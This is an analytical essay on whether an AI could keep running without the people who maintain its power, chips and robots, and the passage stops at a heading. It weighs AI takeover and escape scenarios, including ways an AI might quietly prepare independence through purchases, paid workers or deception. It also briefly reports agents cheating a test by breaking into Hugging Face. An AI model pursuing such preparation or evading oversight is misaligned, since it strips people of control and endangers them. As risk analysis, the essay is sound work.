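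Supply and demand are harder to balance on a small island than on a large grid, and computers add to the difficulty. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on one of its language models, describes how thousands of chips that pause or start together can change a data centre's demand by tens of megawatts. On an island with 200 megawatts of demand, a sudden increase of 20 megawatts is 10%, and by the formula above the frequency would fall by 0.75 hertz per second. But an AI that ran both the power station and the data centre could schedule its computing to keep demand steady, whereas human grid operators have much less control over a city's demand.

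People or robots still have to move coal with bulldozers, deliver diesel, clear debris from a dam's intakes and replace transformers that burn out. Refuelling a reactor takes many specialised workers. Data centres need workers too. Noelle Walsh, the head of Microsoft's data-centre operations, said in DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* that the company was looking at robots mainly for moving heavy servers and still needed people.

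An AI without bodies might therefore extend its power supply from a day to months at a few favourable sites. Data centres near dams would have the best chance.

### A satellite and a sunken data centre

In two real cases, machines ran for a long time without some of the help they normally get.

Galaxy 15, a television satellite operated by Intelsat, stopped responding to commands on 5 April 2010. By the middle of May, Intelsat had sent it between 150,000 and 200,000 more commands, according to SatNews' *Galaxy 15 ‘Zombiesat’ Gone Wrong* (2010). Its solar panels and broadcasting equipment still worked, so it kept retransmitting any signal it received in its band as it drifted past other satellites. *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident* (Weeden, 2011) compares it to an open microphone. Other satellites had to make 15 manoeuvres to limit the interference, and in December Galaxy 15 briefly disrupted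 a data feed to the US National Weather Service.

Galaxy 15 stopped because nobody was steering it. The satellite used spinning wheels to stay pointed at the Earth, and without help from the ground the wheels gradually reached the limit of the momentum they could absorb. Clark (2010), in *Engineers back in contact with Galaxy 15*, reports that engineers expected this to shut the satellite down in August, but it kept going until mid-December, when its panels turned away from the sun and its battery ran flat. On 23 December, after 262 days, the electronics restarted and the satellite began accepting commands again.

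Weeden attributes the loss of control to an electrostatic discharge, while in Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite* an Intelsat executive blames the satellite's firmware. Both could be true if a discharge disrupted the firmware. Either way, Intelsat lost control of a satellite that kept running, and regained it because the satellite's power failed.

Engineers build satellites to work without repair, which gave Galaxy 15 an advantage over equipment on the ground. Intelsat expected it to serve until 2022, about 17 years after its launch, but it lasted less than nine months without its controllers.

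In June 2018, as a test for Project Natick, Microsoft sealed 12 racks of ordinary servers in a steel cylinder 12.2 metres long, filled it with dry nitrogen and lowered it 36 metres to the seabed off Orkney, Scotland. Microsoft planned for up to five years without maintenance. It raised the cylinder in July 2020, after 25 months and eight days.

Microsoft puts the number of servers at 864, while DCD reports that six of 855 failed, compared with eight of 135 in a control group on land. DCD's counts work out as follows:

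- Under the sea: 6 ÷ 855 = 0.7%, or about 0.3% a year.
- On land: 8 ÷ 135 = 5.9%, or about 2.8% a year.

Microsoft thinks the main reasons were the nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and the absence of people bumping into things. The counts are too small for the eight-to-one ratio to be precise, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. In this case, at least, keeping people away from the hardware seems to have made it last longer.

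But Natick was unattended only inside the cylinder. The servers drew 240 kilowatts from the Orkney grid, staff on land monitored them, and the sea cooled them. The experiment shows that sealed computers can run without repair for two years as long as people keep supplying everything else.

### How fast chips wear out

Suppose an AI did have a reliable source of power. If a constant fraction λ of its working chips failed each year and nothing replaced them, the number left after t years would be:

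N(t) = N₀ · e^(−λt)

N₀ is the number of chips at the start. Half are left when t = ln 2 ÷ λ, which is 0.693 ÷ 0.09 = 7.7 years at 9% a year.

However, the losses would affect a large cluster immediately. If 9% of its chips failed in the first year, a cluster of 16,000 would lose 1,440, or about one every six hours.

The figure of 9% comes from the training of Llama 3. Over 54 days on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and another 72 from the fast memory attached to them:

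(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) = 9.1% a year

However, an interruption doesn't always mean that a chip has died. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports on a cluster of 128 second-hand GPUs that ran for a year. Of the 58 incidents recorded, 50 needed only a reset, which software can often do without anyone present. Eight parts had to be replaced: five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU. One GPU in 128 is a replacement rate of 0.8% a year, though the team had tested the chips beforehand and thrown out the weak ones.

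Meta's newer figures fall in between. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs. With the usual eight GPUs per server, that is a rate of about 10% per GPU per year from all causes. Faults in the GPUs and their memory account for roughly a third of that, or 3.3%. The paper also reports a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, nearly three times as often as the smaller cluster's rate would predict. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one every 30 minutes for a cluster of that size.

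Other sources give much higher rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in IBM's AI clusters. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, derives a rate of 0.3 a year from the 18,688 GPUs in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019.

| Source of the rate | λ per year | Half left after | First-year losses from 16,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
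| Cao and colleagues, dead GPUs only | 0.8% | 89 years | One every 70 hours |
| Salpekar and colleagues, GPU faults | 3.3% | 21 years | One every 17 hours |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, GPU and memory faults | 9% | 7.7 years | One every 6 hours |
| *ReviveMoE*, IBM's hardware failures | 24–60% | 1.2–2.9 years | One every 1–2 hours |
| *GATE*, from Titan | 30% | 2.3 years | One every 2 hours |

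The rates differ partly because they count different things, so 9% is best read as a reasonable middle value. The 89-year figure is absurd. It comes from assuming that old chips fail no faster than young ones, which was badly wrong for Titan.

Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that the Titan supercomputer at first had about one GPU failure a week, or roughly 0.3% of its GPUs a year. The rate began to climb in 2015, after about two and a half years. At its peak, Titan was losing 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU, equivalent to 23% a year. The cause was a manufacturing fault on the cards that heat and age made worse, and GPUs at the top of a rack, where it was hottest, failed soonest. Staff had replaced about 9,500 GPUs by July 2017, although the manufacturer had stopped making the part.

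Ageing can matter more than the early failure rate. If λ is 3% a year for the first five years and 25% a year after that, half the chips have failed after 7.2 years. At a constant 3%, that would take 23 years.

All of these clusters had staff who kept the rooms cool and removed bad parts. Without staff, heat would probably be a bigger threat than age, because one failed cooling unit can affect a whole row of racks. The network hardware looks more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites monthly failure rates at Alibaba of 0.057% for the links between servers and switches and 0.051% for the switches, which is less than 1% a year for each.

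An AI could keep running after some of its chips failed. Training a large model usually requires all the chips at once, but running a finished one takes far fewer. Cao and colleagues ran a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters on 16 old GPUs. At a failure rate of 9% a year, a given group of 16 has only a 24% chance of getting through the first year without a failure, so software would have to keep regrouping the working chips. If it could, 8,000 such GPUs would still be enough for 500 copies. The same reasoning applies to the most advanced models, though they need many more chips per copy.

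The chips would therefore last for years, while the electricity for most of them would last for days.

### Why off-grid solar would last longest

Equipment with its own solar panels and batteries avoids most of these problems. It needs no fuel deliveries, and a failure at a distant power station can't cut its power. A small controller only has to balance the output of a few panels against the demand from whatever is connected nearby.

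Crump expects that after a week without a grid, only high-priority sites such as hospitals and radio stations, and places with solar or wind charging, would still have backup power. The hospitals and radio stations would depend on people bringing them fuel. A National Geographic article suggests that an automated microgrid, a small local network with its own solar or wind power and batteries, could run by itself for days, weeks or possibly years. The article argues for building microgrids and its estimate is a guess, but the reasoning is sound.

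Solar-powered systems would eventually fail through age. Batteries hold less charge each year, power electronics burn out and dirt builds up on the panels. The panels would probably outlast everything connected to them, since manufacturers commonly guarantee them for about 25 years.

Solar power could in principle run an AI cluster. A cluster of 16,000 modern chips might draw 20 megawatts. If solar panels average a fifth of their rated output, it would need about 100 megawatts of panels, plus batteries that could supply 280 megawatt-hours over a 14-hour winter night. Solar farms and batteries of that size exist, but they are usually connected to the grid, and many would shut down with it. Most fully off-grid equipment today is much smaller. The last machines running would probably include weather stations and remote phone masts, though the networks they transmit to would have stopped working.

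## What machines would need to maintain and reproduce themselves

Solar panels may last 25 years and chips perhaps five to ten, so machines that only stayed switched on would still wear out within a few decades. To last longer, they would have to make new parts, which takes mines, refineries, chip plants and robots, all working without people.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk at METR, proposed a self-sufficient AI population as a milestone for forecasters. She defined it as AI systems and supporting industry that could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". Reaching it depends on what people have built as well as on how capable the AI is. An AI might be able to maintain a power station through robots, but if human crews still did the work, the robots wouldn't be there when the crews were gone. Cotra expects any gap between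 AI being able to do such work and actually doing it to be short, because AI companies and chipmakers will hurry to automate whatever they can.

The definition has three requirements. The machines have to stay powered, which mostly means operating and repairing existing equipment. They also have to replace worn-out parts, which takes factories. Finally, the population has to grow. Cotra notes that it could grow for a while by using software to fit more copies onto the same hardware, but it would eventually need more chips and electricity.

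Factories that can replace all of their own parts can also grow in number, because they can build a second set of factories if they have enough ore and energy. A machine economy that replaced everything but never grew would not meet Cotra's definition, but it could outlast people just as well as one that grew.

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that machines would need to sustain themselves, from self-repair to the supply of spare parts. Most of the list came from conversations with ChatGPT, and chatbots also rated how hard each item would be, so the paper is more useful as a checklist than as evidence. Yamakawa also argues that people have leverage over AI systems while those systems need them for upkeep, and may choose to delay the systems' self-sufficiency to keep it. Gruetzemacher suggests ways to preserve some of that leverage, such as robots whose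 hardware won't run without cryptographic authorisation, and power-station emergency shut-offs that only a person can operate.

### The work people do now

Each of Gruetzemacher's five survival dependencies already runs partly by itself:

| Dependency | What software and machines do | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data centres | Move work away from failed servers | Swap parts, service pumps and chillers, install racks |
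| Networks | Send traffic around a fault | Splice fibres, climb masts, repair undersea cables from ships |
| Robots | Repeat a task in a fixed place | Set up new tasks, free stuck machines, replace motors and batteries |
| Production | Move materials, control furnaces and machine tools | Mine, load, inspect, adjust and repair |
| Electric power | Adjust output, disconnect faulty lines | Deliver fuel, refuel reactors, replace transformers |

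Chip plants are among the most automated factories. Carriers on overhead rails take sealed boxes of wafers from one machine to the next, and workers rarely touch a wafer. But TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people. Many of them maintain the machines or correct processes that have drifted off target.

Automation in mining varies widely. In Western Australia, Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and ore trains from a control room in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, though crews at the mines still do the repairs. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, some miners dig cobalt with hand tools. Ports are mostly unautomated. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, reported in 2021 that automated terminals had only about 4% of the world's container capacity, and even there dockworkers usually fasten and release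 the containers on the ships.

Power stations vary widely in how many people work at them. Companies run many dams, wind farms and small gas turbines from distant control rooms, with nobody on site for most of the day, while a typical American nuclear plant employs between 500 and 800 people.

Machines have taken over much more operating work than repair work, because repairs vary and often happen in awkward places. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debate how far this will change. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, because a fixed machine with a human helper is usually cheaper than a robot that can do everything. If there were no people, the work would stop at the part that hadn't been automated.

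Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. Nobody has counted them, and she would like someone to map what humans and machines each do at every stage. She thinks a future AI population might need only thousands of people, with cameras and earpieces so that the AI could direct them. Lee thinks this is far too few because the jobs are so spread out. For example, if an essential material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

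### One chip from quartz to data centre

The chip supply chain shows how hard replacement would be. In outline, an AI processor reaches a data centre like this:

| Stage | What happens | Who does it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw silicon | Furnaces use carbon to strip the oxygen from quartz | Many companies, mostly in China |
| Purification | Chemical plants turn the silicon into a gas, distil it and deposit it as a solid with less than one impure atom in a billion | For chips, a few companies in Germany, Japan and the US |
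| Wafers | Machines pull a single crystal from molten silicon and saw it into discs | Five companies make most of them |
| Circuits | Machines print, etch and coat layer upon layer, in more than 1,000 steps over about three months | For the most advanced chips, mainly TSMC |
| Memory | Other plants make stacks of fast memory | Three companies make nearly all of it |
| Packaging | Machines join the processor to its memory | A few companies, with TSMC the largest for AI chips |
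| Installation | Technicians fit servers into racks and connect power, cooling and cables | Many companies |

The silicon in a wafer can come from fairly ordinary quartz, although Cotra's short version of this chain has robots digging up high-purity quartz and making wafers from it. The high-purity kind goes into the crucible that holds the molten silicon, because impurities from the crucible would spoil the crystal. Most of it comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Crucibles wear out quickly, often after a single crystal, so a chip industry needs a steady supply. Hurricane Helene stopped the Spruce Pine mines in September 2024, and they began producing again about two weeks later because people repaired them.

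Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print the finest circuits. Inside each machine, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, creating plasma that emits light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Mirrors from the German company Zeiss direct the light, because glass lenses would absorb it. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, each with its own supply chain.

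Some of those supply chains are circular. ASML's chipmaking machines themselves contain chips, as do the furnaces, the pumps and the trucks at the mine. A population of machines would therefore have to keep all the stages running at the same time.

### What only the workers know

The written instructions for running the machines may be incomplete, even if every machine is intact. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing but leaving the equipment and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants, because so much depends on what particular workers know, such as the settings that stop one machine from causing a certain fault.

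TSMC's experience in Arizona gives this some support. In 2023 the company postponed production at its first plant there from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and sent technicians from Taiwan. The plant later succeeded, so the knowledge can move to a new place within a couple of years, at least when experienced people bring it.

Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge, because chip plants can't keep up with demand and automating them would be profitable. She adds that more capable systems could work out what they hadn't learned by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. Trial and error is slow in a chip plant, though. If a wafer takes three months to finish, an AI that waits for each result before trying again gets only four complete runs a year. It could test single steps much faster and run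 many experiments at once, as engineers do now, but some faults appear only in the finished chip.

The profit motive is also weaker further up the supply chain. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, asked who would bother to train AI to make the thousands of minor components. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would learn many such jobs together, much as language models learned to write essays and code at about the same time.

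### How many robots there are

Factories were using a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, and the federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026. Most of these robots are arms or other fixed machines that do one job, such as welding or moving parts.

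Humanoid robots matter more here because they could, in principle, use tools and buildings designed for people. There are far fewer of them, and the figures for 2025 vary by source. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the highest. The research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000, according to Fortune (2026). A federation press release, LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), gives about 7,000, but counts only robots taller than 140 centimetres and excludes those sold for research and entertainment.

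Shipments of humanoid robots have since risen quickly. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports another 16,000 in the third quarter, which brought the nine-month total to more than 38,000.

Most of these robots don't do industrial work. In the first half of the year, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, which comes to about 4,000 robots. Those shares are rising, and companies are moving some trials into regular use. But 4,000 robots is far fewer than the tens of millions of people in Cotra's guess.

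### Hands or minds

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful, but they disagree about why. If the robots' bodies are adequate and their software is poor, better software could make every existing robot useful almost overnight. If the bodies are the problem, somebody has to design and manufacture new ones.

Lee doubts that robots' bodies are capable enough. People find dancing hard and picking up an egg easy, while for robots it is closer to the reverse, because gripping something without crushing it takes exactly the right force. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the Roomba maker iRobot, predicts in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that no amount of spending on training will give current humanoids skilled hands. Part of his case is that touch is complex. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch alone, according to Fortune (2025). Collier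 adds that robots without good touch sensors can't collect the data from which software would learn to use touch, so poor hands may be one reason the software that controls robots is also poor.

Cotra leans towards the view that robots are limited more by their minds than by their bodies, as she thinks was true of self-driving cars. Those cars don't see as people do, but they make up for it with radar and laser sensors. Robot hands might similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared.

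One way to separate the two explanations is to let a person control the robot. If a skilled operator can do a job through the robot's arms and cameras, the body is good enough for that job. Researchers at Stanford University did this in 2024 with Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot on wheels that cost about $32,000. Although it had simple grippers instead of fingers, people controlling it could cook a meal. This supports Cotra on household tasks, but it is little evidence that such a robot could replace a bearing in a vacuum pump.

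MERICS's *Embodied AI*, a report from a German institute that studies China, finds that Chinese humanoids struggle to insert small parts and assemble cables, and that many of the impressive videos show robots following a script or controlled by a human operator. The founder of UBTech, a leading manufacturer, says the robots are half as efficient as a person in factories. That might be enough, because a robot working at half speed for 20 hours a day does more than a person on an eight-hour shift, as long as it can do the task at all.

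Lee also worries about repair. A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries, whereas a robot may need a new elbow motor after a week. If a robot runs for 40 hours between breakdowns and each repair takes 10 hours of another robot's time, a quarter of the robots' labour goes on repairs. If each repair took more than 40 hours, the robots couldn't keep themselves going even with unlimited spare parts. Human technicians do this work today, so nobody knows how close current humanoids are to that limit.

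Price is a barrier now but might not be one later. MERICS cites a calculation that a humanoid would be worth buying in China at 160,000 yuan, or two years of a worker's labour costs. The average price is 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. If there were no workers to hire, that comparison would no longer apply. The machines would still have to use materials, energy and labour to build each robot, but they could accept a much lower return than a factory owner would.

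Lee concedes that robots' poor hands might not matter much if the robots were cheap and reliable, since people could redesign equipment with bigger knobs. That seems right, and it considerably weakens the argument from dexterity, because machines designed for robots to repair wouldn't need human hands. But today's power stations and chip plants weren't built that way, so somebody would have to convert them first.

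### Closure

In the study of self-replicating machines, closure is the share of its own parts that a production system can make, measured by mass or by number of part types. The field goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself.

A machine containing a complete plan of itself would seem to need a plan of the plan, and so on forever. Von Neumann solved this by using the plan twice. A constructor builds what the plan describes. A copier then duplicates the plan without interpreting it, as a photocopier would, and a controller puts the duplicate into the new machine. If the plan describes a constructor, a copier and a controller, the new machine can reproduce in the same way.

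Von Neumann's machine picks its parts out of a surrounding store, so his design explains how to copy the instructions but not how to make the parts. A 1980 NASA study tried to solve this problem with an outline for a lunar factory that would start from about 100 tonnes of equipment, dig up Moon soil, refine it and build more of itself. The engineers thought it could make roughly 90% to 96% of its own parts. Rockets would bring the rest from Earth. The engineers called these "vitamins", meaning light items that are hard to make, such as microchips and precision bearings.

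Robert Freitas, who worked on the NASA study, and Ralph Merkle surveyed the field in their 2004 book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They show that how complex a self-replicating machine must be depends heavily on what its surroundings provide. A machine that finds finished parts can be simple, while one that starts from rock must be able to do nearly everything a whole industry does.

Suppose an AI population has 1,000 tonnes of machinery, and 10% of it wears out each year. If the machinery can make 95% of its own replacements by mass, the other 5% has to come from outside:

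1,000 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.95) = 5 tonnes a year

A stock of 50 tonnes would last ten years. Higher closure stretches the stock:

| Closure | Outside parts needed each year | How long 50 tonnes lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 5 years |
| 95% | 5 tonnes | 10 years |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 50 years |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tonnes | 500 years |
| 100% | None | No limit from parts |

Closure below 100% can delay failure but not prevent it. Growth would be harder than maintenance, because at 95% closure, building a second 1,000 tonnes of machinery would use up the entire 50-tonne stock of outside parts at once.

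The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because it treats all outside parts as interchangeable. The system stops when it runs out of any one essential part, even if tonnes of bearings remain.

Closure by mass can also be misleading, because a set of factories could make 99.9% of its own mass and still be unable to make any chips. The largest AI processors contain about 1.5 grams of silicon each, so a tonne would be enough for more than 600,000 of them. But light parts are easy to store, and an AI with a stockpile of chips could run for a long time without a chip plant if the chips didn't deteriorate in storage. Companies have little reason to stockpile them, since they want to use new chips before better ones come out.

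Existing machines are far from being able to reproduce themselves without outside supplies. RepRap, a 3D printer that an academic project released in 2008, can print about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts, and its owner has to buy the motors and electronics. The Japanese company FANUC has used robots to assemble robots since 2001, reportedly for up to 30 days at a time without supervision, so Gershenson and Čejková (2021) go too far when they write in *Artificial Life* that factories in which robots build robots have never existed. But FANUC's factory doesn't make its own steel, magnets or chips, so it can't reproduce itself unaided.

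### Turchin's case and simpler technology

Some accounts of AI takeover assume that AI could do without a supply chain by using nanotechnology, meaning microscopic robots that build copies of themselves from common materials. Alexey Turchin, a writer on existential risk, argues in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that this assumption puts many people off because they think nanotechnology and superintelligence are both unlikely. He therefore supposes that neither is possible and asks whether AI could still replace humanity.

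In Turchin's scenario, an AI secretly takes power in one country through human puppets. Before it attacks everyone else, it builds an economy there in which robots make robots and humanoids operate machinery designed for people. Turchin's main claim is that any such scenario must include independent robotic infrastructure. An AI could kill everyone without robots, but then it would stop running too. It could also rule the world without robots by forcing people to work for it. It needs robots only to keep running in a world without people.

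That argument is convincing and follows almost directly from the survival dependencies. Turchin's timetable is much less convincing. He names chip plants as the main difficulty, yet suggests the whole build-up might take around a year. A single chip plant usually takes two to four years to build, even with experienced builders and the world's suppliers. No country today contains every stage of advanced chipmaking, so an AI that controlled one country would have to keep trading with others or recreate the stages it lacked. Turchin also thinks the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the present world economy, and admits this would be hard to hide.

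The best reply to the supply-chain problem is that machines needn't copy human industry. People built today's supply chains to make products cheaply in huge numbers. An AI that prioritised independence over cost and volume could choose slower, more wasteful methods that need fewer specialised suppliers. For example, an electron beam can draw a circuit directly onto a wafer, without ASML's mirrors and tin droplets. It draws the pattern bit by bit, so one wafer may take many hours, while an extreme ultraviolet machine can print a layer on more than 150 wafers an hour. Chipmakers already use electron beams to make the master patterns for ordinary chip printing.

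Using older kinds of chip would also simplify production. Several companies made machines that could print Nvidia's leading graphics processor of 2006, which did about 0.35 trillion calculations a second on 155 watts. The H100, an Nvidia AI chip from 2022, does nearly 1,000 trillion on 700 watts, at the lower precision that AI uses. Matching one H100 would take almost 2,900 of the old processors and about 440 kilowatts. Part of the improvement came from tailoring chips to AI, so a modern design made with the old equipment would do much better than the 2006 processor, but matching an H100 would still take many of these chips and far more electricity.

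Simpler technology makes closure easier, but an AI using it would need more power stations, more buildings and more robots to look after them, all of which wear out too. It would still need pure silicon, clean rooms, vacuum pumps and dozens of chemicals, which even old chips require. None of this rules the approach out, and machines with no deadline could operate slowly. But nobody has built such an industry, even as an experiment, and an AI would have to finish it before the chips it was already running on wore out.

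## Whether an AI could outlive its human maintainers

Until machines have an industry of their own, an AI that killed everyone would probably stop running soon afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of the view that advanced AI will kill everyone, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, replied that both sides can lose a conflict, and that killing all humans would be a form of suicide for an AI without such an industry.

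### The suicide argument

The argument has three premises:

1. AI systems depend on people for electricity, replacement chips and much else.
2. An AI that has never done this work can't be confident that it could, so killing the people who do it would be a gamble.
3. An AI with long-term goals has to keep running in order to pursue them, so it wouldn't take the gamble.

If all three are true, an AI with long-term goals would not kill everyone until it had shown that it could manage without them. After that, the argument gives no reason to think people would be safe.

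The first premise is true today. Most power grids would fail within days without staff, and AI Impacts puts the lifetime of GPUs at only five to seven years. But an AI might not need the grid or new chips straight away.

### One chip, a solar panel and two robots

Participants in an online debate about AI risk used a thought experiment to explore whether an AI could outlive its human maintainers. Suppose everyone suddenly dies, leaving one AI with the abilities of a brilliant human scientist. It runs on a single chip powered by a solar panel and controls two robots remotely. Whenever the robots salvage another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots can also build more robots from scrap. Data centres and homes hold a huge number of usable chips, and the AI would take great care of them because nobody would be making more.

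The sceptic in the debate replied that power stations would fail within weeks and the chips would then be useless. The other participant pointed out that the solar panels don't need the grid. Many home systems shut down when the grid fails, but a resourceful engineer could rewire them using car batteries. The sceptic then agreed that an AI starting off the grid could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and with difficulty.

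The power supply, at least, looks manageable. Sixteen old GPUs can run a language model with 70 billion parameters. If each draws 300 watts and the other equipment adds a quarter, they need:

16 × 300 × 1.25 = 6,000 watts

If the panels average a fifth of their rated output, the system would need 30 kilowatts of them, or about 75 ordinary panels. Running through a 14-hour night would take 84 kilowatt-hours of storage, roughly the capacity of a large electric car's battery. A 70-billion-parameter model can't do brilliant scientific work, and a better one would need more hardware, but plenty of unused hardware would be available.

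Whether the robots could do the work is much less clear. They would have to handle high-voltage wiring, repair each other and build new robots faster than the old ones broke beyond repair. The AI would also have to start making chips within two or three decades, before most of the solar panels wore out. People took 24 years to get from the first transistor, in 1947, to the first commercial microprocessor, and they had the support of whole industrial economies. The AI would have their textbooks and some of their machines, but it would start with only two pairs of robot hands.

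Salvage could plausibly keep a capable AI running for years if it already had suitable robots and off-grid power when people disappeared. An AI that wanted to survive could try to arrange this in advance.

### Preparing in the open

AI Impacts accepts that an AI could practise the necessary skills first, but thinks people would notice. It may be very hard to tell whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its goals, but it is much easier to tell whether it is making chips or running its own power grid.

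In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science-fiction writer Kaveh (2026) makes a similar objection to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI kills everyone in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. Kaveh argues that moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated worldwide attack without being caught.

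This is a good argument against a secret build-up, but the build-up might not need to be secret. Companies already automate factories to make money, so people would see the new factories and pay for them anyway.

A reader commenting on the AI Impacts post complained that it leaves out the AI's perspective, and with it some obvious ways to make the problem easier. The reader suggests imagining the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company who wants to help an AI keep running without people. The officer could approve solar panels and batteries for a data centre, order extra spare parts and choose suppliers with automated warehouses, and could justify each on ordinary business grounds. These decisions wouldn't make an AI independent, but many of them over several years would make it less risky for the AI to do without people.

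Readers also replied to a copy of the post on the forum LessWrong, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" means transformative AI). One doubts that there is any human skill an AI couldn't relearn, given senses and hands as good as ours. Another argues that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would already have made itself independent. That doesn't follow, because killing people could be much easier than running a chip industry. The same reader adds that such a capable planner would probably foresee the problem. This argument is more convincing, but it supports AI Impacts' third premise.

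### Keeping the workers

An AI could avoid the gamble by keeping people at work. AI Impacts replies that it would have to persuade or enslave everyone with the relevant skills worldwide, which is harder than winning over a small, chosen group. But most of these people might not need persuading. A technician at a power station works for wages and may never meet the owners, so an AI that controlled the company could keep paying the technician.

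Cotra writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while still depending on people for important physical work. A LessWrong reader expects that the route to AI self-sufficiency that takes the fewest resources would involve keeping some humans around, possibly for generations.

Coercion would be harder because somebody has to enforce it. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that AI is unlikely to take over by military force. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones and other equipment. Even AI agents with total control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled almost none of it. People guard and operate most American military equipment, and it isn't connected to the internet. Until that changes, an AI would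 probably have to rely on money, deception or human allies.

If the AI keeps its workers alive, AI Impacts' conclusion still holds, but people could lose control of the world without the AI taking the risk the argument describes.

### Systems that don't plan ahead

AI Impacts is not sure that advanced AI will have long-term goals. An AI without them wouldn't be deterred from killing everyone by the prospect of its own end, but it would also have less reason to do it. The usual explanation for why an AI would kill everyone is that almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with control over more resources. AI Impacts acknowledges that an AI without such goals might still do it, since some humans kill others and then themselves.

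The worst case in *One does not simply replace the humans*, another LessWrong post, is an AI that wants everyone dead and doesn't care about surviving. It might only need to hack a single nuclear weapon to set people against each other. But pockets of people might survive, so an AI that wanted to be sure everyone was dead would have a reason to keep running so that it could check.

An AI might also make a mistake. One LessWrong reader imagines a successor to ChaosGPT, a 2023 experiment in which somebody told an AI agent to destroy humanity. The successor plays the part of an evil AI without thinking through the consequences, and seizes a large share of the world's computers, communications and power. When it later needs maintenance, it tries to phone the right people, but nobody answers and the phones no longer work.

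An AI that wipes out its human maintainers by mistake seems a more realistic worry than a suicidal one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to cheat on a test, so AI systems can already do serious damage in pursuit of a short-term task. Wiping out the maintainers would be terrible for people, but the machines would then stop working too, and no machine economy would follow. The argument that killing humans would be suicide for an AI is therefore better evidence that rogue machines wouldn't last than that people would be safe from them.

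### A race between two industries

Korhonen (2026), in *KILL ALL HUMANS...and then what?*, turns the argument into a small mathematical model. It tracks human industry (H), machine industry (M) and working computers (C), each on a scale from 0 to 1:

dH/dt = r·H·(1 − H) − D·H

dM/dt = b·C·S·(1 − M) − w·M

dC/dt = k·(S − C)

Human industry recovers at rate r, and the AI disrupts it at rate D. Machine industry grows at rate b and wears out at rate w. It can grow only while it has computers and industrial support (S). Human industry provides this support until M passes a threshold, after which machine industry can increasingly provide its own. The number of working computers rises and falls with this support, at a speed set by k.

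Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and machine industry wears out at 10% a year. While human industry is intact, S and C are both 1, and M rises towards a ceiling of b ÷ (b + w). At a build rate of 10% a year, the ceiling is 0.5, so machines never become independent however long the AI waits. At 20%, the ceiling is 0.67, and machine industry starting from nothing passes the threshold after 7.7 years.

If the AI attacks immediately, with a disruption rate of 50% a year and a recovery rate of 10%, human industry halves in about 18 months. The machines lose most of the human support they rely on long before they can replace it, and human and machine industry both collapse.

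These rates, like Korhonen's, are invented, so they don't show how likely any outcome is. They illustrate why an AI that waits is more likely to survive, and why waiting is useless if machines wear out too fast. The model makes waiting look safer than it is because it leaves out the chance that people discover the plan or switch the AI off.

### Ten years or fifty

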